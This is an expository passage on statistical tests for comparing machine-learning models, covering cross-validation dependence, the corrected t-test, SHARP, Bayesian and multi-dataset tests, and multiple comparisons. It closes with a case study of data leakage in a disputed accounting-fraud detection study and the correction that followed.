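Only the first term shrinks as J grows. More repetitions average out the randomness in how the team divided its data, but they all reuse the same sample. A paired t-test estimates the variance as S²/J, where S² is the sample variance of the differences. Positively correlated differences lie closer together than independent ones would, so S² averages only σ²(1 − ρ). The estimate is therefore too small by a factor of 1 + Jρ/(1 − ρ).

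If the correlation between differences were 0.1, the share of the data in each test fold, the paired t-test would have a type I error rate of 15% with ten differences, 57% with 100 and 74% with 300. A researcher who computed enough differences could therefore make almost any two methods differ significantly.

A single run of cross-validation isn't enough to estimate ρ and correct for it. The run gives only the average and the spread of the differences, but there are three unknowns: the true mean, σ² and ρ. A small spread could come from a small σ² or from a high correlation. *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2003) proved that no estimator of this variance is unbiased for every distribution of the data. Any usable test therefore has to make an extra assumption or change how it divides the data.

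### Pooling the scores for DeLong's test

After cross-validation, each transaction has one score from each method, produced by a model that did not train on that transaction. Pooling these out-of-fold scores would allow a single DeLong's test on all 284,807 transactions, with 492 frauds instead of the 98 in a 20% test set.

The pooled scores come from ten different models, whose scales may not match. Suppose the first fold contains a fraud with a score of 0.60 and a legitimate transaction with 0.50. In the second fold, the model gives lower scores, 0.45 for a fraud and 0.35 for a legitimate transaction. Each model has an AUC of 1 on its own fold, but the pooled AUC is only 0.75 because the second fraud scores below the first legitimate transaction.

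Pooling also breaks the assumption of independent cases. All the scores in one fold depend on the same trained model, and every case helps to train the models that score the other folds. DeLong's formula has no term for these dependencies, so its standard error is usually too small for comparing methods.

Repetition makes this much worse if the team stacks all the scores in one file. After 30 repetitions, each fraud appears 30 times, and DeLong's standard error falls by a factor of about 5.5 even though the data contain no new frauds. If the 30 copies had identical scores, a test with a correct 5% error rate would falsely reject 72% of the time.

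### Simulations with methods of equal quality

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, measured these errors on four large datasets.

| Dataset | Task | Algorithm | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST Digits | Recognize a handwritten digit | Logistic regression | Accuracy |
| UK Biobank | Predict age from the volumes of 101 brain regions | Ridge regression | Share of variance explained |
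| Covertype | Tell one type of forest cover from all others | Extra Trees (randomized decision trees) | Accuracy |
| KEGG | Predict a property of a metabolic network | Extra Trees | Squared error |

To measure the type I error rate, the researchers needed pairs of different models with equal expected performance. They drew a sample of 100 to 2,000 cases and made two copies. They shuffled the labels of the same share of cases in each copy, between 10% and 100%, but chose the cases independently. They then ran the same algorithm on the same folds of both copies and tested the models against the original labels. Neither copy had an advantage, so any significant difference was a type I error.

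They repeated this on up to 100 non-overlapping samples for each of 140 combinations of dataset, sample size and share of shuffled labels. They used three ways of choosing the algorithm's settings for each combination, which made 420 scenarios.

The table shows how often each test found a significant difference at the 0.05 level. The researchers usually ran the paired t-test on the average performance in each fold, but on KEGG they also ran it on the individual cases. They ran DeLong's test only on Covertype, the one dataset with two classes.

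| Test | Dataset | One run of 10-fold cross-validation | 30 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired t-test, fold averages | All four | about 19% | 77% |
| Paired t-test, fold averages | Covertype | 13% | 72% |
| DeLong's test | Covertype | 21% | 77% |
| Paired t-test, fold averages | KEGG | 24% | 81% |
| Paired t-test, individual cases | KEGG | 38% | 84% |

The t-test's rates on all four datasets are close to the 15% and 74% calculated for a correlation of 0.1. A correlation of about 0.13 would match the 19%. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses the ranks of the differences instead of their values, performed about as badly. With 30 runs, both tests had an error rate significantly above 5% in every scenario.

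DeLong's test did worse than the t-test on Covertype, and Zeng and colleagues attribute this to its use of individual cases. Scores in the same fold come from the same model, so they may be more strongly correlated than averages from different folds. The KEGG results support this explanation, because the same t-test did worse there when it used individual cases. The Covertype comparison is weaker evidence, because DeLong's test compares AUCs and the t-test compared accuracies.

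These errors are mistaken conclusions about the methods. Some of DeLong's significant results may still be correct about the particular models, because two models trained on differently shuffled labels will usually differ slightly in true AUC. Chen's group and Seshan's group had a similar disagreement over nested models. Zeng and colleagues accept paired tests on a single held-out set but advise against a single split for small samples, because the result can depend heavily on which cases fall into the test set.

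None of the four datasets had a rare class, and Covertype had two classes of almost equal size, so the rates of 21% and 77% may be different for fraud data. But the dependence comes from the overlap between folds, which is the same however rare fraud is.

### The corrected resampled t-test

Nadeau and Bengio's corrected resampled t-test makes the smallest change to existing practice. It assumes that ρ equals the share of the data in the test fold. Substituting S² = σ²(1 − ρ) into the variance formula gives

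t = average difference / √[S² × (1/J + n_test/n_train)],

with J − 1 degrees of freedom. An ordinary paired t-test has only 1/J inside the round brackets. In 10-fold cross-validation the extra term is 1/9, and it stays the same however many times the team repeats the procedure.

*Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example with 50 differences, the number that five runs of 10-fold cross-validation would produce. Their average is 0.025 and their standard deviation is 0.040. The ordinary test has a standard error of 0.0057, so t = 4.42 and p = 0.000055. The corrected standard error is 0.0145, which gives t = 1.73 and p = 0.091. If the average and standard deviation stayed the same, no number of repetitions could raise the corrected t above 1.88, so the difference would never become significant.

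The test's accuracy depends on how close its assumed correlation is to the true one, which varies with the algorithm and the data. With 300 differences from 10-fold cross-validation, a true correlation of 0.2 instead of the assumed 0.1 would raise the type I error rate to about 19%. A true correlation of 0.05 would lower it to about 0.5% and greatly reduce the test's power.

In Zeng and colleagues' simulations, the corrected test's error rate was significantly above 5% in 19% of scenarios with 5 folds and in 44% with 10 folds. An alternative simulation design did not produce this excess. The corrected test therefore removes most of the excess error but does not guarantee a 5% error rate, and it appears safer with 5 folds than with 10.

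The correction also works only on results from individual folds. Some researchers first average the ten folds of each repetition and then enter the 30 averages into the formula. These averages are much more strongly correlated than single-fold results because each one uses the whole dataset, so the error rate is high again.

### The 5×2 tests

Dietterich's own proposal reduces the overlap. The team splits the data at random into halves A and B, trains both methods on A and tests them on B, then swaps the halves. It does this five times, and within each repetition the two training sets share no cases, and neither do the two test sets. The table gives invented AUC differences (method B minus method A).

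| Repetition | Tested on half A | Tested on half B | Half the squared difference, S² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.000050 |
| 2 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.000008 |
| 3 | 0.009 | −0.001 | 0.000050 |
| 4 | 0.003 | 0.011 | 0.000032 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.000018 |

The statistic is the first difference divided by the square root of the average S²:

t = 0.015/√0.0000316 = 2.67.

With five degrees of freedom, p = 0.044. But the numerator uses only one of the ten differences. If the team had swapped the labels of the two halves in the first repetition, the numerator would have been 0.005 and p would have been 0.41.

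Alpaydin (1999), in *Combined 5 X 2 Cv F Test*, noticed that the result could change with factors that should not affect it, and proposed a statistic that uses all ten differences. It divides the sum of their squares by twice the sum of the S² values. In the example,

F = 0.000666/0.000316 = 2.11,

which gives p = 0.21 on 10 and 5 degrees of freedom. In Alpaydin's simulations, this version had a lower type I error rate and higher power than the t version.

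Both versions treat the five repetitions as if they were independent, although all five divide the same cases. In practice this does little harm. Dietterich found the t version's error rate acceptable and its power slightly higher than that of McNemar's test. He recommended the t version for algorithms fast enough to run ten times. Zeng and colleagues also found that both versions kept the error rate to 5% but had low power.

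### The empirical test of differences

A few brain-imaging studies use a test that needs no variance formula. The researcher counts how many of the J differences favour each method, and the p-value is twice the smaller share. If method B does better on 260 of 300 folds and worse on 40, p = 2 × 40/300 = 0.27. For p < 0.05, B must do better on at least 293 folds.

The test rarely gives a false alarm because it uses the standard deviation between single folds, σ√(1 − ρ), instead of the uncertainty in the average, which is σ√ρ with many repetitions. The two are equal when ρ is 0.5, and below that the test is too cautious. When ρ is 0.1, the standard deviation between folds is three times the uncertainty in the average, so the test needs a gap about three times as large as a correct test would. Zeng and colleagues found that it had the lowest power of the established tests that allow for fold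 dependence, and that its 95% intervals contained the true difference almost 100% of the time.

### SHARP

Zeng and colleagues designed their own test, SHARP (Split-HAlf RePeated), so that the data themselves would reveal the correlation. It has four steps:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves.
2. Run cross-validation separately inside each half, and average the differences between the methods within that half. This gives two numbers.
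3. Repeat with new random halves, for example 60 times.
4. Estimate σ² and ρ from the 120 numbers, and divide their overall average by its standard error.

The two numbers from one repetition are independent because the halves share no cases. The variance of the difference between them is therefore 2σ², which provides an estimate of σ². Numbers from different repetitions do share cases, so they tend to lie closer together, and how much closer they lie provides an estimate of ρ. With J repetitions, the variance of the overall average is

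σ²[1/(2J) + ρ(J − 1)/J].

The method still assumes that results from any two repetitions have the same correlation, but the researchers do not have to guess its value. To compute the p-value, they estimate both quantities under the null hypothesis and compare the resulting z with a normal distribution. This version controlled errors better than the others they tried.

For the power simulations, the researchers shuffled labels in only one of the two copies, so the method trained on the other copy was truly better. The next table shows their findings and how much computation each test needed in the versions they ran.

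| Test | Share of the data in each training set | Training runs per method | Type I error rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5×2 t-test | 50% | 10 | Controlled | 27.8 percentage points below SHARP |
| 5×2 F test | 50% | 10 | Controlled | Above the 5×2 t-test, below SHARP |
| Corrected t-test, 5 folds | 80% | 300 | Too high in 19% of scenarios | Slightly below SHARP, or similar |
| Empirical test of differences | 80% or 90% | 300 | Controlled | Lowest of the established tests |
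| SHARP, 5 folds | 40% | 600 | Controlled in nearly all scenarios | Highest |

With 100 samples per scenario, an observed error rate has to reach 10% before its confidence interval excludes 5%, so a test with a true rate of 7% would count as "controlled" in most scenarios. SHARP's 95% intervals contained the true difference 96% of the time. The corrected t-test's intervals averaged 95% coverage with five folds, but coverage varied widely between scenarios.

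SHARP's main drawback is that it compares the methods on half the data. On the European card data, each half would contain 246 frauds, and 5-fold cross-validation within a half would train on about 197, compared with 394 for ordinary 5-fold cross-validation on the full data. Suppose method B is a complex model that outperforms method A only when trained on more than 300 frauds. SHARP would then favour A, and the bank would deploy the worse method, no matter how well SHARP controls its error rate. Zeng and colleagues therefore suggest the corrected t-test when data are scarce.

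The same difficulty affects the other tests to a lesser degree, since a bank usually trains its final model on all its data. Dietterich pointed out that every such test must assume that the gap between two methods changes only slowly with the size of the training set. A team can check this by comparing the methods on several smaller training sets of different sizes and seeing whether the gap grows.

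According to *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (2020), a 10-fold procedure can target the average true error of the ten models it trained, rather than an average over all possible training sets. A claim about this target is narrower than a claim about a method and broader than a claim about one model. Comparing similar methods this way requires care. *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (2025) identified an unexpected failure of a common procedure for quantifying confidence in the difference between two algorithms, and warned against reading too much into small differences.

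### The probability that two methods are practically equal

A p-value of 0.091 from the corrected t-test does not give the probability that method B is better, or that the difference is large enough to matter. In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016) argued that researchers want those probabilities and should abandon significance tests. They also objected that no two classifiers are exactly equal, so a test with enough data will always reject the null hypothesis.

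Their alternative for a single dataset is the Bayesian correlated t-test. It starts from a prior distribution, which describes the analyst's beliefs about the true difference before seeing the results, and updates it to a posterior distribution. With the uninformative prior they chose, the posterior is a t distribution centred on the observed average difference, with the standard error from the corrected t-test as its spread. The analyst also sets a region of practical equivalence, which serves the same purpose as the margin in an equivalence test. Benavoli and colleagues used −0.01 to 0.01 for accuracy.

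For the 50 differences with an average of 0.025 and a corrected standard error of 0.0145, the posterior gives these probabilities:

| Conclusion | Probability |
|---|---|
| Method B better by more than 0.01 | 0.85 |
| Difference within 0.01 either way | 0.14 |
| Method A better by more than 0.01 | 0.01 |

Benavoli and colleagues made a decision only when one probability exceeded 0.95, which is the best rule if a wrong decision costs 20 times as much as making none. A bank can replace that ratio with its own costs, and might act on a probability of 0.85 if switching is cheap.

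They compared five classifiers in pairs on 54 datasets, using ten runs of 10-fold cross-validation and making 540 comparisons in all.

| Corrected t-test | Comparisons | Practically different | Practically equal | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 199 | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| Not significant | 341 | 0 | 74 | 267 |

About 30% of the significant differences were therefore not clearly large enough to matter. The Bayesian test also found equivalence in 74 of the non-significant comparisons, which a significance test cannot do. But 40 of those 74 compared a decision tree with a slightly modified version of itself. For the other nine pairs of classifiers, the test found equivalence in only 34 of 291 non-significant comparisons, or 12%.

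The Bayesian test is still affected by fold dependence. It uses Nadeau and Bengio's value for the correlation, so its probabilities are overconfident whenever the true correlation is higher. Its conclusions also depend on the region the analyst chooses. A region of 0.01 either side of zero would be too wide for the fraud team, because it would count the AUC lead of 0.005 as no difference.

### Comparisons over many datasets

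A result from one bank's data supports a conclusion only about that bank's transactions. To claim that a method is better for fraud detection in general, a researcher needs several datasets, and the dataset then becomes the unit of analysis. With one dataset from each of three banks, the sample size is three, regardless of the number of transactions or folds.

In 2006, Janez Demšar recommended the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for comparing two methods across several datasets, in an article that became the standard guide. The test takes the AUC difference on each dataset, ranks the differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the negative ones. Suppose method B beats method A by 0.004, 0.007, 0.012, 0.009, 0.001 and 0.015 on six datasets and loses by 0.002 and 0.005 on two. The losses have ranks 2 and 4, which sum to 6. If each difference were equally likely to be positive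 or negative, 28 of the 256 possible patterns of signs would give a rank sum at least this extreme in either direction, so p = 0.11.

With five datasets, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.063, so the test can never be significant at the 0.05 level. With six, the smallest is 0.031, which requires the same method to do better on all six. Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend the test only for more than five datasets and warn that power is low with fewer than ten. For two to five datasets, they suggest running a valid test on each one and checking informally whether the results agree.

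Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Even Need More Data?*, applied this approach to language models that classify rows of a table without labelled examples. For each of 24 datasets, they averaged a model's AUC over repeated runs and subtracted 0.5, the value for random guessing. They then applied a one-sided signed-rank test to the differences. Treating each dataset as one observation was sound, but the scoring rules could undermine the test because they replace any AUC below 0.5 with one minus that AUC. If the replaced values entered the test, no difference could be negative, and even a model that guessed at random would appear significantly better than guessing.

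With many datasets, the signed-rank test has the opposite weakness. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) points out that it easily rejects the null hypothesis for very small differences. For example, if method B's AUC were higher by 0.0005 on each of 24 datasets, p would be about one in eight million. The test also ignores the uncertainty in each dataset's difference, so a difference measured on 98 frauds counts as much as a difference of the same size measured on 4,064.

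The paper proposes a hierarchical model that accounts for both problems. The model treats the true difference on each dataset as a draw from a common distribution. It also models the noise and correlation in each dataset's cross-validation results, so noisy datasets have less influence. With a region of practical equivalence, the analyst can conclude that two methods are about equally good.

For three or more methods, Demšar recommended Friedman's test. On each dataset the researcher ranks the k methods from best to worst, then averages each method's ranks over the N datasets. If R₁ to R_k are the average ranks, the statistic is

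12N/[k(k + 1)] × [R₁² + … + R_k² − k(k + 1)²/4],

and under the null hypothesis it approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. If the result is significant, Nemenyi's test shows which pairs differ. Two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are further apart than the critical difference,

q × √[k(k + 1)/(6N)],

where q comes from a table and allows for the number of pairs.

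Credit-scoring benchmarks, which compare methods for predicting who will default on a loan, have used these tests on AUCs from a handful of lenders' datasets, which is very little data for the purpose. With ten methods and eight datasets, q is 3.16 and the critical difference is 4.8 ranks, so a method that came second on every dataset would not differ significantly from one that averaged sixth place. With 24 datasets, the critical difference would still be 2.8 ranks.

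Ranks also discard the size of each difference, so a lead of 0.0001 counts as much as one of 0.05. And the result for two methods depends on which others are in the benchmark. Adding weak methods that always finish last raises the critical difference, even though the two leading methods perform exactly as before.

### Many comparisons

Ten models make 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, a researcher who tested every pair at the 0.05 level would expect about two significant differences by chance.

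The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 45 tests, p has to fall below 0.0011, so the gap has to exceed 3.26 standard errors instead of 1.96. This limits the chance of even one false finding to 5%, but it reduces power. At an AUC of 0.95 and a correlation of 0.8, detecting a gap of 0.005 with 80% power would take about 6,200 frauds instead of 2,900.

Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and never rejects fewer hypotheses. It compares the smallest of k p-values with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. For five p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.20, Bonferroni's limit is always 0.01, so only the first is significant. Holm's limits start at 0.01, 0.0125 and 0.0167, so the first two are significant and the third is not. Grushina and colleagues used Holm's method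 for their five language models.

A bank that only wants to know whether any of nine candidates beats its current model needs nine tests instead of 45, and can then detect the same gap with about 4,800 frauds. But correcting for multiple comparisons does not fix a p-value that was calculated as if the folds were independent.

### The best of many models looks better than it is

Teams often train many models, choose the one with the highest AUC on a test set and report that AUC. The reported value is too high on average, because the chosen model usually did well on those cases partly by chance. The more models the team tries, the larger this bias is likely to be.

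The table shows the average size of this bias when all the models have a true AUC of 0.95 and their estimates have a correlation of 0.8.

| Models tried | Bias with 98 frauds | Bias with 4,064 frauds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0006 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 0.0016 |
| 100 | 0.017 | 0.0027 |

On a 20% split of the European card data, the best of ten equally good models would therefore appear to have an AUC of about 0.961. This apparent gain is twice the 0.005 the fraud team hopes to find, and it would disappear on new transactions. Different settings of one algorithm count as different models here, so an automated search can easily try 100.

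Picking the best of several models before testing it also invalidates DeLong's test. Suppose ten candidates and the bank's current model are all equally good, and the team tests only the candidate with the highest measured AUC against the current model. The team would find that candidate significantly better about 14% of the time, instead of the 2.5% that a two-sided test allows in that direction. Correcting for ten comparisons would restore the error rate, but the estimated gap would still be too large.

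The cleanest solution is to choose the model on one set of cases and evaluate it on a separate set. The selected model's AUC on the second set is unbiased however many models the team tried. When frauds are few, this is a serious drawback for training and selection, which can't use the frauds in the final test set. Nested cross-validation needs no permanent test set. It repeats the whole selection inside each outer training set and uses the outer test fold only to evaluate the selected model. It measures the performance of the whole training and selection procedure, so comparing two such procedures still requires a test that allows for dependence between folds.

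### Choosing a test

The choice depends on what the team wants to conclude and how much data it has.

| Question | Data | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two finished models has the higher AUC? | A test set that neither model has used | DeLong's test, with a confidence interval for the gap |
| Which of two finished models makes fewer errors at a chosen threshold? | A test set that neither model has used | McNemar's test |
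| Is the best of many candidates better than the current model? | One set for selection and another for testing | DeLong's test on the second set only |
| Which method trains better models? | Enough for several separate training sets | Analysis of variance over the training sets |
| Which method trains better models? | One dataset that is still informative when halved | SHARP |
| Which method trains better models? | One small dataset | Corrected resampled t-test, preferably with 5 folds |
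| Which method trains better models? | One dataset and time for only ten training runs | 5×2 F test |
| Are two methods equal for practical purposes? | One dataset | Bayesian correlated t-test with a margin fixed in advance |
| Is one method better across banks? | Two to five datasets | A valid test on each dataset and an informal check for agreement |
| Is one method better across banks? | Six or more datasets, preferably at least ten | Wilcoxon signed-rank test or the Bayesian hierarchical model |
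| Which of several methods differ across banks? | Many datasets | Friedman's test followed by Nemenyi's, or signed-rank tests with Holm's correction |

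## A disputed accounting-fraud study

Even a gap of 0.053 between two AUCs, about ten times the fraud team's 0.005, can be hard to interpret when the frauds are few and related to one another. In *Detecting Accounting Fraud in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms*, Bao, Ke and colleagues (2020) compared three models for finding companies that had misstated their accounts, and reported that their own model beat the other two "by a large margin". A critic then found that some of the fraud cases used for testing were also in the training data, and the authors published a correction.

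### The models and the data

The positives come from Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Releases, in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) describes accounting violations it has acted on. Each row of data is a firm-year, or one company's accounts for one year. Walker (2021), in *Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, counted 146,045 firm-years from 1991 to 2014. Of these, 964 (0.7%) were fraudulent, and they came from 413 enforcement cases.

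The new model, RUSBoost, builds many small decision trees in sequence. Each tree trains on all the frauds and a random sample of the other firm-years, with extra weight on cases that earlier trees got wrong. The model's inputs are 28 raw items from the accounts, such as total assets and inventories. One benchmark is a logistic regression on 14 financial ratios, adapted from a 2011 model by Patricia Dechow and colleagues. The other uses an older machine-learning method, the support vector machine, and converts the raw items into a large set of ratios.

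The authors tested the models on each year from 2003 to 2008, retraining them each time on earlier years. For the 2003 test, the training data ended in 2001. Their summary, *Introducing Machine Learning to Corporate Fraud Detection* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020), gives the averages over the six years. NDCG@k measures how many frauds a model places in its top 1% and how high it ranks them.

| Model | AUC | In brackets | NDCG@k | In brackets |
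|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.672 | 0.167 | 0.028 | 0.479 |
| Support vector machine | 0.626 | 0.012 | 0.020 | 0.171 |
| RUSBoost | 0.725 | none | 0.049 | none |

### What the figures in brackets are

The summary does not label the bracketed figures, but they are almost certainly p-values for the comparison with RUSBoost. They cannot be standard deviations, because six non-negative yearly scores that average 0.028 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.07. An earlier version of the study, *Detecting Accounting Frauds in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms* (Bao, Ke and colleagues, 2015), reports two-tailed p-values from paired t-tests on yearly results for three test years. The published version probably uses the same test on six.

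If so, RUSBoost's AUC was significantly higher than the support vector machine's but not the logistic regression's. Neither difference in NDCG@k was significant, although RUSBoost's score was 75% above the logistic regression's.

The p-values also imply confidence intervals. With six pairs, p = 0.167 corresponds to t = 1.62, so the gap of 0.053 between RUSBoost and logistic regression has a standard error of 0.033 and a 95% interval from −0.03 to 0.14. That interval is too wide to show whether RUSBoost is much better than logistic regression or slightly worse. For RUSBoost's gap of 0.099 over the support vector machine, the interval runs from 0.03 to 0.17.

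### Six yearly AUCs or one test on all the cases

A t-test on yearly AUCs treats each year as one observation. It is appropriate for testing whether RUSBoost would also do better in other years, because yearly results vary with the training data and the kinds of fraud committed. But six observations give the test little power. If the yearly gaps vary as much as these p-values imply, the true gap would have to exceed 0.11 for an 80% chance of a significant result. The years are also not independent, since each training set contains the previous one and some companies appear in several test years.

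The t-test also gives every year equal weight, although some years had very few known frauds. The data Bao and colleagues used in 2015 had 52, 39, 27, 11, 4 and 1 known frauds for the years 2003 to 2008, a total of 134. With those counts, an equally weighted average AUC would be about as noisy as the AUC from a single test set with 25 frauds.

The 2020 data should contain more frauds, because the SEC often takes years to publish a release. The 2015 version listed 514 fraud firm-years for 1991 to 2002. If the later data kept all of these, at most 450 of the 964 could fall in the test years. The true number is lower, since the 964 also include frauds from 2009 to 2014.

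DeLong's test would use the individual firm-years instead. Each year has its own pair of trained models, as each fold does in cross-validation, so the analyst should calculate placement values within each year and then combine the yearly AUC differences, giving more weight to years with more frauds. The result would apply to these trained models in this period.

The table shows estimates of what DeLong's test would give for an AUC gap of 0.053, based on Hanley and McNeil's variance formula. Some companies committed fraud in several years, and the 413 cases cover an average of 2.3 firm-years each. The last column adjusts for this by assuming that the extra years add no information.

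| Frauds in the test years | Correlation between the AUCs | p-value if all firm-years are independent | p-value if repeated years add nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 134 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 134 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| 134 | 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 300 | 0.3 | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| 300 | 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| 300 | 0.8 | below 0.001 | 0.001 |

The two models use different algorithms and different inputs, so a correlation of 0.8 is probably too high. RUSBoost may well have ranked these firm-years better overall, but the strength of the evidence depends heavily on how many separate companies the frauds came from.

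### Sixteen frauds against nine

Bao et al.'s second claim concerned the firms that a regulator would investigate first. Gow (2022), in *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?*, quotes their finding that RUSBoost's top 1% contained 16 frauds over the six years, compared with 9 for the logistic regression, a difference they called economically significant. Each model flagged about 355 firm-years, of which 4.5% were fraudulent for RUSBoost (95% interval 2.8% to 7.2%) and 2.5% for the logistic regression (1.3% to 4.7%).

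An exact paired test, like the one for disputed frauds in an earlier section, uses only the hits that one model found and the other missed, so its result depends on how many hits the models shared.

| Hits found by both models | Found only by RUSBoost | Found only by logistic regression | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 9 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 14 | 7 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 11 | 4 | 0.12 |
| 7 | 9 | 2 | 0.07 |
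| 8 | 8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 7 | 0 | 0.016 |

The difference is significant only if the models shared at least eight of the nine hits, which is unlikely. Walker's doctoral dissertation, *Machine Learning and Corporate Fraud Detection* (2021), compared another boosted-tree model with Dechow's regression over 20 years. Each model had 27 hits in its top 1%, but they shared only five. At that rate, the models here would have shared about two of the nine, giving a p-value of about 0.19.

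Even these p-values are too small, because the hits are firm-years, and those from the same company are not independent. A company's accounts change slowly, so a model that ranks it near the top one year is likely to do so the next. The car-parts maker Delphi, for example, accounted for two of RUSBoost's hits, in 2003 and 2004. Suppose the models shared all nine hits and the seven extra ones came from only four companies. Counting companies instead of firm-years would then raise the p-value from 0.016 to 0.125.

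### Fraud cases in both the training and the test data

A fraud that lasts several years can appear in both the training and the test data. The SEC's case against Delphi covered 2000 to 2004. If the training data label Delphi's accounts for 2000 and 2001 as fraudulent, a flexible model can learn to recognize Delphi and flag it again in 2003. This is leakage, meaning that the model uses information it would not have had in practice, since the SEC did not issue its Delphi release until 2006.

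Bao and colleagues knew of this problem, which they called serial fraud. They wrote in their article that when a case spanned the training and test years, they relabelled its training years as non-fraud. Those labels are wrong, as the authors acknowledged, but they match what an analyst would have believed at the time.

Walker found that the procedure missed 17 of the 413 cases. The program looked for the same case number in the training and test data. In these 17 cases, the company had a year with missing data, and the dataset gave the fraud different numbers before and after the gap. The program therefore treated Delphi's fraud, for example, as two unrelated cases and left the early years labelled as fraud. The 17 cases accounted for 10 of RUSBoost's 16 hits.

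Walker restored the original case numbers and reran the study's program, and the number of hits fell to 9. Running it on the unchanged data gave 15 hits, not the published 16, and Walker could not explain the difference. RUSBoost and the logistic regression each had 9 hits on the restored data, so the result was a tie. Walker nevertheless concluded that the logistic regression was better, because 2.63% of the firm-years it flagged were fraudulent, compared with 2.5% for RUSBoost.

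In the dissertation, Walker also questioned the gap between the training and test years. The SEC took about four years on average to issue a release, so a model trained on data up to 2001 and tested on 2003 would learn from many frauds that were not yet public. The table shows RUSBoost's hits after each change.

| Test year | As published | Original case numbers | Four-year gap | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
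| 2003 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2004 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 2005 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2006 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2007 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2008 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 16 | 9 | 8 | 4 |

The effect of the longer gap is harder to interpret than the effect of the case numbers. The longer gap removes labels that the model should not have had, but it also removes the most recent two years of legitimate training data. A fair comparison would also retrain the logistic regression with the longer gap, which might reduce its hits below nine.

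### The reply, the correction and the journal's investigation

Bao, Ke and colleagues first defended their results in *A Response to “Critique of an Article on Machine Learning”* (2021). They found no evidence that the treatment of serial fraud or missing values altered their conclusions. They argued that Walker should have adjusted the number of trees after changing the training labels, and reported 10 hits after doing so themselves. They also argued that the case number alone might not be the right way to define a serial fraud, since an event during the training period could reveal part of the fraud.

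In *Rejoinder to the Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, Walker (2021) replied that 10 hits was close to 9 and far from 16. In the authors' new table, the logistic regression also had the higher NDCG@k, 0.0273 compared with 0.0237. Walker added that the authors had still not explained why a gap in the data should make one fraud count as two.

In 2022, the authors published an erratum in the *Journal of Accounting Research*, where the original article had appeared. They attributed the problem to a coding error that had left about 10% of the spanning fraud cases in the training data unchanged. Gow lists the corrected figures for 2003 to 2008:

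| | Original article | Erratum |
|---|---|---|
| RUSBoost's AUC | 0.725 | 0.7228 |
| RUSBoost's NDCG@k | 0.049 | 0.0237 |
| RUSBoost's hits in the top 1% | 16 | 10 |
| Logistic regression's hits in the top 1% | 9 | 8 |

RUSBoost's AUC was still about 0.05 higher than the logistic regression's. But the difference between 10 hits and 8 is not significant, no matter how many hits the models shared. The p-value is 0.81 if they shared none and 0.50 if they shared all eight. The erratum also emphasized the years 2003 to 2005, in which RUSBoost still had the higher NDCG@k.

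Walker objected again in *Erroneous Erratum to Accounting Fraud Article* (2022), arguing that the error was in the dataset and that the program had worked as intended. Walker also counted 8 hits for RUSBoost instead of 10, which would tie it with the logistic regression, and disputed the erratum's account of which test years the authors had originally preferred.

Gow concluded that the correction overturned the article's central result and that a reader could easily miss this in the erratum. He suggested that the journal retract the article and republish a corrected version, which would not require a finding of misconduct. He thought similar problems were common in accounting research and credited the journal's data-sharing policy with exposing this one.

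Walker had asked the journal to investigate possible research misconduct. In June 2023 the journal sent Walker an unpublished report, which Klein (2023) describes in *Journal of Accounting Research's Report on Its Own Research-Misconduct Investigation*. The reviewers judged that the evidence did not definitively establish misconduct, and the senior editors agreed and closed the case. Klein, who edits the journal that published Walker's critiques, objected that the report did not examine how the double numbering arose.

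### Errors that a small p-value does not rule out

The 2015 version of the study, which did not adjust for serial fraud, shows how leakage can produce convincing p-values. Its best RUSBoost model placed about 33 frauds in the top 1% over 2003 to 2005, while a logistic regression on the same raw data placed about three. The paired t-test for NDCG@k gave p = 0.001 with only three yearly pairs.

The published model had 14 hits in the same three years, and 8 after Walker restored the case numbers. Serial fraud may not explain the whole fall from 33 to 14, because the authors also changed the inputs and updated the list of frauds. The small p-value did not indicate a problem, because the leak helped RUSBoost in every test year and a t-test gives a smaller p-value when an advantage is consistent.

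DeLong's test would have had the same weakness, because leaked information improves a model's ranking of the test cases. The next table lists what can go wrong in a study like this one and how an analyst might find it.

| Problem | Effect on an ordinary p-value | How to find or correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Few frauds in the test years | The p-value allows for it | A confidence interval shows how much uncertainty remains |
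| Several firm-years from one company | Usually too small | Calculate the variance by company |
| The same fraud in the training and test data | Can be very small for a false advantage | Match companies and case numbers across the two sets |
| Labels that were not yet public | Can be very small for a false advantage | Check release dates or lengthen the gap |
| Settings or test years chosen after seeing the results | Too small | Fix them in advance or test on new years |
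| Frauds the SEC never pursued | No warning | Compare with another source of fraud labels |

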